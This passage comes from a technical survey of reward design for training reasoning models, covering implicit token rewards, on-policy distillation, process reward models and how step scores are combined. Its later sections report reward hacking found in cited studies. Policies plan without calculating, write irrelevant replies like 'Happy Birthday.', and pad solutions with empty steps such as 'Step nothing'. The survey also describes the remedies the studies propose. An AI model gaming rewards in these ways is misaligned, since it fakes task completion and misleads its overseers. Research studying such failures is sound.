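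The training data had 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each. Adding labels for individual steps brought no further improvement. The trained models were useful for choosing among several solutions but were no better at writing solutions.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use these scores during reinforcement learning. Their method, PRIME, works as follows:

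1. The policy and the scoring model start as copies of the same fine-tuned model.
2. The policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers. Problems that are too easy or too hard drop out.
3. The scoring model computes a log-ratio for every token, then trains on the program's verdicts.
4. Each token's multiplier combines the log-ratios from that token onwards with the outcome reward, each measured against a group baseline.

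The average score on seven maths and coding benchmarks was 28.8% before reinforcement learning. After 240 steps, it was 36.9% for RLOO with outcome rewards alone and 41.0% for PRIME. PRIME matched RLOO's training reward in 40% as many steps. Adding PRIME to GRPO raised the average score less, from 36.1% to 37.8%. The scoring model had to be updated during training, because a fixed one became less accurate as the policy's solutions changed.

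One of the paper's comparisons makes it harder to credit the gain to better token scores. Cui and colleagues also tried the running sum of log-ratios as a baseline, with the multiplier

outcome − running sum before the token

This did much worse than using the log-ratios as rewards, which without discounting gives the multiplier

outcome + total of all log-ratios − running sum before the token

The two multipliers differ only by the total, which is the same for every token in a response, so the second multiplier's advantage cannot come from distinguishing better between those tokens. The total may help because it acts as a second, graded judgment of the answer, or because it cancels noise from the scores of earlier tokens.

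*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to agents that act over several turns. It scores each action as a unit and uses the previous version of the policy as the reference model.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In the on-policy form, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token of it with

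log π_teacher(y_t | s_t) − log π_student(y_t | s_t)

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that the score is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. Its average over tokens sampled from the student is minus the KL divergence between the two models. This average is the penalised objective from ordinary fine-tuning with β = 1 and a reward of log(π_teacher/π_ref), so the teacher has the role that the DPO model has in RTO.

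The teacher processes the student's text once and returns the probability of each token in it, without generating any text itself. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) proves that one sampled token per position is enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the divergence at that position. According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), using one sampled token is the most common version, because comparing the models' full vocabularies at every position takes a lot of computation. A compromise is to compare only the student's most probable tokens.

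Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) quotes these figures from Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report. Both later stages started from a similar model trained on text generated by a teacher model.

| Training | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written by a teacher | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
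| Or on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In its replication, Thinking Machines Lab raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. The lab estimates that reaching 70% by training on more teacher-written text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation.

It also ran reinforcement learning on a base model, then used the trained model to teach the original base model. Distillation reached the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning, with 50 to 100 times less computation. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to produce the teacher, which here was the whole reinforcement learning run. Distillation copied a strategy that reinforcement learning had already found, so the saving doesn't apply to discovering one.

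### What a teacher's score rewards

A teacher's token score rewards agreement with the teacher, given the text so far. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) distinguishes this local preference from a verified outcome. A preference label or an answer check depends on how the whole response turned out.

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student must work out how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. It treats the question as arithmetic and ignores the melting. The teacher, which answers the question correctly, gives low probabilities to the tokens that begin the wrong lines of reasoning. But the wrong final answer receives no penalty, because it follows from what the student has already written.

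Suppose the student gives the first token of a mistaken step a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.02. That token scores log(0.02/0.40), or −3.0. If the student gives the wrong final answer a probability of 0.97 and the teacher gives it 0.98, the answer scores +0.01. This is good credit assignment, but it depends on the teacher giving the mistaken step a lower probability than the student does. If the teacher would make the same mistake, nothing in the response is penalised.

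Thinking Machines Lab also rewards each token using only its own score, not the scores of later tokens. A token is therefore not penalised for leading into text to which the teacher assigns low probability. The lab calls including later scores more mathematically correct but found that it did not help in practice. Both versions have the same optimum if the student can match the teacher exactly, but their optima can differ if it cannot. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that when several teachers supply the scores, the best choice of token also depends on the possible continuations.

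The score also transfers habits unrelated to correctness. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a Qwen3.5 model learned a teacher's shorter style of reasoning without any task reward, and its performance held up. This was intended, but a teacher's unwanted verbal habits would earn high scores in the same way. The distillation score is highest when the student reproduces the teacher, whereas a preference can favour a response better than anything the teacher would write.

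Thinking Machines Lab calls this reward "unhackable", since a low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. But those probabilities may be a poor guide on text the teacher would never have produced. For this reason, *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers must check how reliable the teacher is on text the student generates. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a set of notes on a study of the method's failures, describes the single-token estimate as brittle for long outputs.

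### A teacher that has seen the solution

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra information in its prompt, such as a verified solution. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) says the method is popular because it gives detailed feedback, needs no separate teacher model, and trains the student on states it visits itself. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) describes later versions that replace the solution with feedback from the environment, a briefing the model writes for itself, or an answer on which its own attempts agree.

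Bayes' rule shows what these scores measure. If z is the extra information, then

log( π(y_t | s_t, z) / π(y_t | s_t) ) = log p(z | s_{t+1}) − log p(z | s_t)

The token's score is the change in how strongly the text predicts z when the token is added. If z is one particular solution, a token scores well for making that solution easier to predict, so a correct proof that uses a different method may score badly. The equation assumes that the model's probabilities with and without z are consistent with each other, which is only roughly true of real models.

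*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) tested whether such scores distinguish correct from incorrect solutions. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, they did little better than chance, and every version of training that used them did worse than GRPO with outcome rewards alone. On a biology benchmark, the scores distinguished correct from incorrect solutions more clearly, and self-distillation succeeded. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues also consider it unclear when a teacher's token scores help or do harm. Before training, a developer can test how well the scores distinguish the two by scoring a sample of the student's solutions whose answers are known to be right or wrong.

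## What the score of a reasoning step measures

A process reward model (PRM) scores each intermediate step of a solution, usually in mathematics. A high score can mean that the step is correct, that the solution can still succeed from that point, or that the step raised the chance of success. Researchers use the name PRM for models that produce any of these scores, even though the same step can score high on one and low on another.

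### One solution, three scores

Suppose a model solves 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 in the five steps below. The value at any point is the chance that a particular model, continuing from there, reaches the right answer. The values here are invented, starting at 0.70. A step's progress is the change in value over that step. This is the advantage from earlier sections, applied to a step instead of a token.

| Step | Correct? | Value after the step | Progress |
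|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expand: 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 | Yes | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 2. Swap sides: 2x + 5 = 3x − 6 | Yes | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3. Subtract 2x: 5 = x + 6 | No | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| 4. Fix the sign: 5 = x − 6 | Yes | 0.95 | +0.65 |
| 5. Add 6: x = 11 | Yes | 1.00 | +0.05 |

Step 2 gets the full score for correctness, and its value stays as high as step 1's, but it makes no progress. Step 3 is wrong, but its value is not zero because the model sometimes corrects the mistake later. Step 4 makes the most progress because it corrects that mistake.

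A correctness score also needs a rule for scoring the steps after an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels all the text up to and including each step, rather than the step alone, because later steps build on the error and it is then unclear whether they are correct themselves. Once the text contains an error, it stays wrong however it continues. If the first error were in step 3, steps 4 and 5 would also fail, and the model would get no credit for correcting itself.

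Value and progress depend on which model continues the solution. With a strong model that always corrects the sign error, the value would stay near 1, so every step's progress would be near 0.

### Correctness: labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. Their instructions defined a major mistake as a step that states something incorrect, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. This definition mixes correctness with value, since a true statement also counts as a mistake if the solver would have to undo it.

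The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step.

| Training and selection | Wrong answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, selection by an outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
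| Imitation, selection by a step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as imitation, but with more faulty reasoning behind them. The two reward models performed nearly equally, and the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is much smaller than the disagreement among raters.

The outcome-trained model's scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels used to train it. This model predicts at every step whether the solution will end correctly, so it measures value. On short, easy problems a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, which may be why value and correctness were so close. The step-trained model also started from the outcome-trained model's weights, so the two models were not independent.

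Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected far more labels, on harder problems, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, because these reveal its mistakes.

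Labellers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative. The instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also moves towards the solution. Step 2 in the algebra example would be neutral. The labels therefore contain some information about progress, but Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when they scored solutions. This choice made little difference to the results.

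The difference did matter in an early phase of the labelling, when each solution continued from a step that the labeller had accepted. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but brought them hardly any closer to an answer.

The researchers tested the PRM by using it to select one of 1,860 sampled solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The selected solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM's selections were correct for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

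The two reward models in that comparison had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with smaller models. They gave the same solutions three kinds of label:

- marks for each step up to the first error, from the large PRM
- one verdict on whether the solution contained any error, also from the large PRM
- a check of the final answer

When the resulting reward models were used to choose among 500 solutions, step labels gave the best results for every amount of training data. Marking where an error occurred therefore helped more than marking only that the solution contained one. A single verdict on the whole solution also gave better results than checking only the final answer, which rewards right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

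This experiment used labels supplied by a model and tested only selection among finished solutions, not reinforcement learning. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found a near-tie because they had so few step labels.

### Value: labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic procedure:

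1. Cut a solution off after the step to be labelled.
2. Have a model, called the completer, write several continuations. The training data used eight.
3. Check their final answers.
4. Use the share of right answers as a "soft" label, or give a "hard" label of 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 otherwise.

The soft label estimates the value after the step. Using a PRM trained on hard labels as the reward in PPO raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using an outcome-trained reward model instead raised it to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

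The researchers also labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from four continuations matched the hand labels on 86% of the steps, but accuracy fell when they sampled more continuations. The algebra example shows why. After the sign error, each continuation has a 30% chance of success, so at least one of four succeeds 76% of the time, and at least one of eight 94%. More continuations give a better estimate of value but make a hard label more likely to mark the error as correct.

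Hard problems cause the opposite mistake. If the completer succeeds from a correct step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail in 66% of cases, and the step gets a label of 0.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds of mistake on ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error. On problems the completer could rarely solve, its labels tended to put the first error too early. A capable Qwen completer's labels often put the first error too late on problems it usually solved, because the completer could repair the error.

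Their correction divides the success rate after a step by the success rate from the start of the problem and caps the result at 1. It applies to steps shortly before the point where every continuation fails. A step that leaves a 30% chance of success on a problem the completer solves 70% of the time would get 0.43 instead of 1. The label is therefore closer to a measure of progress from the start of the problem.

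In ProcessBench, a model must locate the first error in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that labels every solution correct scores zero. Ding and colleagues' full method raised F1 from 19.9 to 59.1.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares sources of labels for process reward models (PRMs). The last column shows how often the final answer was right when the PRM chose one of eight solutions.

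| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels worked best for finding errors, despite the smaller dataset. Continuation labels on the Qwen data were slightly better than the other labels for choosing right answers, but a majority vote did better still, at 66.2%. One would expect this pattern if human labels measure correctness and continuation labels measure value.

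The results on Omni-MATH, the hardest problems in ProcessBench, also fit the explanation for labels that come too early. The PRM trained on continuations of the Qwen data passed 54.4% of correct solutions there, while the one trained on an AI judge's labels for the same data passed 95.4%.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the judge and the continuations agreed on the location of the error. About 40% of the data remained, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They used this filter to build the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models.

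### Progress: the change in the chance of success

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a step score should measure progress, because a model may need trivial or even wrong steps on the way to an answer. They first object to using value, the chance of success after a step, to rank steps in beam search. A step that lowers that chance from 0.60 to 0.55 would rank above a step in another solution that raises it from 0.30 to 0.50, because the harmful step started from a better position.

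Progress under the policy's own chance of success adds nothing to ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy gradient already weights each step by that advantage on average, so adding α times the same quantity only multiplies the update by 1 + α. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate model, the prover. The multiplier for each step is

(value after the step under the policy) + α × (progress under the prover)

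The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. One that can solve the problem from any point sees no difference between a good step and a useless one, and neither does one that always fails. A convenient choice is a "best-of-K" prover, which samples K solutions from the policy and succeeds if any of them is right. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises p from 0.10 to 0.20:

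| K | Prover's chance before | Prover's chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the policy itself) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In search experiments with Gemma 2B, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. For reinforcement learning on MATH, the researchers trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Adding progress rewards raised accuracy by over 7% compared with outcome rewards alone, whereas earlier automatic PRMs had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. It also matched the outcome-only result with about a sixth of the samples. A 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, so the gain did not come from copying a stronger model.

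Policies rewarded for value under a strong prover learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. A strong prover can still succeed after any number of restatements, so each restatement earns a high score.

### Why values mislead when added up

Jia and colleagues prove that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. The advantages are changes in value, so, as in potential-based shaping, they add up to the final reward minus a starting value that all solutions share. There is no such guarantee when the step reward is the value after the step, which reinforcement learning researchers call the step's Q-function.

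The counterexample has two steps, like a problem where the solver first chooses method A or B and then finishes carefully or carelessly. The policy that supplies the scores always chooses A and always finishes carelessly.

| Solution | True reward | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| A, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
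| B, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

Adding the values makes a careful solution by method B look best, although it earns a third less than the best solution. This happens because the value of choosing B is counted at both the first and second steps. Advantages avoid this because the second step is credited only with the value it adds. The starting value is zero here, so the advantages for each solution sum exactly to its true reward.

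The same problem affects the algebra example. The values of its five steps add up to 3.85. A direct solution that skips the useless step and the sign error might have values of 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00, which add up to 2.75. Adding values would therefore give the longer solution a higher total, while adding progress gives 0.30 for both.

The guarantee for advantages requires accurate estimates and training that credits each step with the progress later steps make. The multiplier of Setlur and colleagues includes later rewards under the policy but only immediate progress under the prover. In the counterexample, if the policy finishes carefully, the first step has a multiplier of 1 for method A and 2/3 + α/2 for method B, so the update favours B, the worse method, once α exceeds 2/3. Setlur and colleagues give a related warning in their theory, that the prover must not rank steps too differently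 from the policy.

### How well process reward models find errors

The table gives ProcessBench results from Zhang and colleagues. The last column covers solutions with a right final answer but a wrong step, which are the hardest cases for a score based on value or outcome.

| Model | F1 | Errors located behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 31.5 | 13.9% |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K, 7B | 56.5 | 38.2% |
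| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 73.5 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 78.3 | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 61.9 | – |
| o1-mini as judge | 87.9 | – |

The last column is an average that gives four sets of problems equal weight, although one set has only seven cases. With every case weighted equally instead, the 72B model located about 66% of these errors.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, scored higher than all the specialised process reward models (PRMs). The PRMs' low scores therefore don't show how well the best AI systems can check mathematics.

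Progress among specialised models has been slower. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall ProcessBench result, more than a year after its release, though the paper's method beat it by 4.2% on the MATH portion. A PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) addresses the cost of labels differently, by training a PRM on a language model's own judgments of where the first error lies.

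Comparing models on a second benchmark, PRMBench, is harder because its problems come from PRM800K, which is also often used for training. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) therefore excludes models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench results.

### Sound reasoning or plausible wording

PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, according to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). In one extreme case, the Qwen team's PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data passed 95.0% of correct solutions on Omni-MATH but located the error in only 4.0% of flawed ones. The paper attributes this bias partly to the training data, since even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

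Lightman and colleagues give an example of a wrong step that their own PRM accepted. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The step counts five ways for the bags to end up with the same contents, one for each colour they could exchange. This sounds reasonable, but Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from, so there are ten ways.

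Zhang and colleagues found that four open PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so these models' scores may depend more on whether the answer looks right than on the steps before it.

None of these results isolates the effect of style on the score. A PRM might accept the mistake about the coloured balls because the sentence is fluent or because the counting is hard to check. Researchers could test this directly by writing a correct step and an incorrect step in both clear and clumsy prose, then comparing the scores. In a survey of credit assignment, Zhang asks for a similar check on claims about a step's effect and treats PRM scores as proxies until researchers calibrate them against sampled continuations or deliberate changes to the step.

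## Adding step scores, multiplying them or taking the worst

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, but ranking the solution or training on it usually requires a single number. Adding the scores lets good steps make up for bad ones. If the scores are multiplied or only the lowest is used, one bad step can give the whole solution a low score.

Suppose a solution has three set-up steps that score 0.9 each, a wrong calculation that scores −0.8 and a closing step that scores 0.5. The table compares it with the same solution plus a fourth set-up step, a version that stops after the three set-up steps without answering, and a correct solution scoring 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The product requires probabilities, so that row converts each score s to (s + 1)/2, which turns 0.9 into 0.95 and −0.8 into 0.10.

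| Rule | Flawed solution | With a fourth set-up step | Set-up only | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Product | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.857 | 0.694 |
| Minimum | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Last step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The extra set-up step raises the sum and leaves the minimum unchanged. But every rule except the sum ranks the unfinished solution above the correct one. Adding steps can lower a minimum or a product but never raise it, so these two rules favour stopping early, whereas the sum encourages more steps.

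The logarithm of the product of the step probabilities equals the sum of their logarithms. *MM-PRM* (2025), a study of maths problems with images, lists this sum among several rules for combining scores. No term in the sum is positive, so padding a response with extra steps cannot raise it.

### Choosing among finished solutions

When the candidate solutions already exist, the choice of rule often matters little. Lightman and colleagues found that the product did slightly better than the minimum but was slightly biased against solutions with more steps. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the average did slightly better than the minimum, and the maximum did poorly. The paper still uses the minimum, on the principle that one error invalidates a proof. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) isolates the effect of the rule by keeping the candidates and their step scores fixed.

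What the scores measure can matter more. If each score is the chance of eventual success, Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last one, because it already takes the whole solution into account. In the algebra example, where the solver made a sign error and then corrected it, the scores were 0.80, 0.80, 0.30, 0.95 and 1.00. The minimum is 0.30 and the product 0.18, although the final answer is right. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also found that the last score worked best for a model trained on success rates.

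### PURE: credit from the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noted that researchers often select solutions by their lowest step score but train on the sum. Their method, PURE, trains the policy to maximise the average of the lowest score instead. If step w is the worst of n steps, the credit for step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The steps before the worst one get the same score as it does because they led to it. Later steps get zero credit because they don't affect the minimum. For the flawed solution above, the credits before subtracting a baseline are as follows.

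| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up 1 | 0.9 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| Set-up 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Set-up 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Closing step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

PURE implements this rule by transforming the scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone:

r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / ( exp(−r_1 / T) + … + exp(−r_n / T) )

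The fraction is a softmax weight, which is largest for the lowest score. A lower temperature T concentrates the weights more sharply on that score. At T = 0.1, the setting in the main experiments, the transformed score is almost exactly −0.8 for the wrong calculation and almost zero for the other steps. The last column shows each step's credit, which is the sum of these transformed scores from that step onwards. At T = 1, the transformed scores would add up to only −0.09, because the good steps would still offset most of the error.

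Because its weights depend on later steps, PURE can bias the updates in the same way as attention-based redistribution. Suppose one step has scored 0.4, and the final step can score either 0.5 or 0.3. The 0.5 step gives a higher minimum, but it gets no credit because the earlier step is the worst. The 0.3 step would itself be the worst and get a credit of 0.3, so the update favours the worse step. At T = 0.1, the 0.5 step gets 0.13 and the 0.3 step gets 0.22, which is still the wrong order. Negative scores would not cause this reversal here, so it mainly concerns solutions without serious errors.

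### What PURE achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to fine-tune three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. They compared training with process rewards alone, with final-answer checks alone, and with process rewards plus final-answer checks on a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five maths benchmarks, using the best saved version of each policy.

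| Base model | Before | Process rewards | Answer checks | Process rewards and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Process rewards alone did about as well as answer checks, and runs with process rewards needed about 30% of the training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. When the researchers summed the scores instead, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

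The 53.3% average depends heavily on AMC23, a small benchmark of 40 problems, where the combined reward reached 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for either reward alone. Without AMC23, the averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are 46.0% for the combined reward, 45.4% for process rewards and 45.3% for answer checks. The combined reward's lead over answer checks was spread more evenly across benchmarks for the other two models.

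### Three forms of reward hacking

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which policies obtained high process rewards without solving problems.

- **Thinking without solving.** Under the sum, the policy learned to plan and never calculate. In one example, it lists seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression but doesn't carry them out. Planning steps score well, and attempting the calculation risks a negative score.
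- **Writing one step.** The policy avoided the double line breaks that separate steps and put everything into a single long step. The baseline caused this, and the sum did not.
- **Writing nothing relevant.** The policy answered with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response. The process reward model reads from left to right and scored these openings highly without knowing that nothing would follow.

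The faulty method subtracted the average step reward of the other responses at every step. If that average is 0.2, a ten-step solution loses 2 points and a one-step solution loses 0.2. This baseline was invalid because it depended on how many steps remained. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a per-token baseline that does not grow with the number of steps.

In all their runs with process rewards alone, models eventually produced irrelevant responses, even when each response was scored by its worst step. In one run, this began at training step 270. Adding answer checks helped, but when the researchers doubled the process rewards, Qwen2.5-7B began producing long, repetitive responses that the checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

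### Levels and changes

Cheng and colleagues conclude that summation is the main cause of reward hacking with process rewards. However, they summed each step's score rather than the change in score from the previous step, so any step with a positive score raised the total, whether or not it brought the solution closer to an answer.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, giving 5 points for a correct answer plus the process reward model's score for every step. The policy learned to raise its reward by adding short, meaningless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One solution earned 146.42 points with steps such as "Step nothing", which scored 0.13, so 39 such steps would earn more than the 5 points for a correct answer.

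Summing the changes in a running score removes this incentive, because the intermediate values cancel. If the running score starts at zero and then equals the latest step's score, the changes in the flawed solution are 0.9, 0, 0, −1.7 and 1.3. They add up to 0.5, the score of the last step, and another set-up step scored 0.9 would not change the total.

This works well if the scores measure the chance of success, since a solver who corrects an error should recover the lost credit. It works badly if they measure whether each step is correct, because the last step would earn 1.3 points for being acceptable by itself even though the wrong calculation remains.

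For correctness, the running score can be the lowest step score so far. Its changes are then 0.9, 0, 0, −1.7 and 0, which add up to the minimum, −0.8. The minimum is therefore also a sum of step rewards, each depending only on the text up to that point. This version also avoids PURE's reversal, because after a step scored 0.4, a final step scored 0.5 gets a reward of 0 and one scored 0.3 gets −0.1.

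Summation itself is therefore not the problem. The advantage-based rewards discussed earlier are also sums of changes. Zhang describes another method, PRL, which derives its step rewards from a regularised training objective and also arrives at advantages.

The PURE experiments do not show how much the minimum itself helped, because they include no run that summed changes. The sum and the minimum also differ in scale. If each step can score up to 1, a ten-step solution can earn up to 10 under the sum but only 1 under the minimum, so the same KL coefficient has a much weaker effect under the sum. Training on the average score would have helped separate the effect of scale from the effect of the rule.

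Summing the changes in score prevents padding, but it does not stop a policy from ending early. In the example, stopping after the set-up earns 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the flawed solution and 0.8 for the correct one. Preventing early stopping requires either a reward for reaching the right answer or a process reward model that gives unfinished solutions a low final score.

### Clipping and differencing

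Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

min(r_k − η, 0)

With η = 0.5, the flawed solution's rewards are 0, 0, 0, −1.3 and 0. Extra steps can never raise the total, just as they can never raise the logarithm of a product of step scores.

Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the last step gets zero and the one before it keeps its full score. For the flawed solution, this gives 0, 0, 1.7, −0.8 and 0. These differences run in the opposite direction from progress, so they add up to the first step's score, 0.9.

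Under Delta, the process reward model affects a response's total reward only through the first step's score. Training, however, uses the reward-to-go at each step, which for every step before the last equals that step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer. The current step's score also appears with a minus sign in the previous step's reward, but reward-to-go leaves out earlier rewards, so the score isn't cancelled. Delta is useful here because of this omission, which biases attention-based redistribution.

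The table shows accuracy on MATH in percent. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token instead of sampling one.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Correct answer only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| With summed step scores | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| With Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| With Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The result for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, before performance deteriorated further. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse but improved accuracy little over using the reward for correct answers alone. Across six models, using both changed greedy accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 points and raised sampling accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

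Simpler corrections for length were less reliable. Dividing the scores by the number of steps, or subtracting a penalty that grows with each step, could still leave a solution with enough repetition ranked above the original. Standardising the scores only delayed the problem, and greedy accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also uses an average. It combines the proportion of correct steps in a solution with a reward for the final answer. An average has a fixed upper limit, but a model can still raise it after an error by adding easy steps. The study compares the steps with a reference solution, which should make this padding harder.

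*Cliff* (2026) divides a wrong solution at its first mistake. Each token before the mistake gets a fraction λ of the advantage that a token in a correct solution would get, minus an offset b. If the result is positive, a wrong solution can gain from a longer valid opening. With b at about 0.05, preventing this requires a very small λ, so the main experiments set λ to zero. The paper points out that a longer opening may contain real progress rather than padding. Only the judge can distinguish the two, by assessing the text rather than its length.

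### Why DeepSeek set process rewards aside

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unsatisfactory, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training process.

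DeepSeek found these models useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but judged their benefits too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It added that its failures do not mean the approach cannot work.

Because of concerns about reward hacking, DeepSeek avoided all learned reward models for reasoning tasks, including those that score only the outcome. It trained R1-Zero on rule-based rewards for correct answers and for format, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that large gains are possible without step scores, but not whether good step scores would have made training faster. The account of the failed attempts includes no figures that would settle that question.

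### Evidence from 2026

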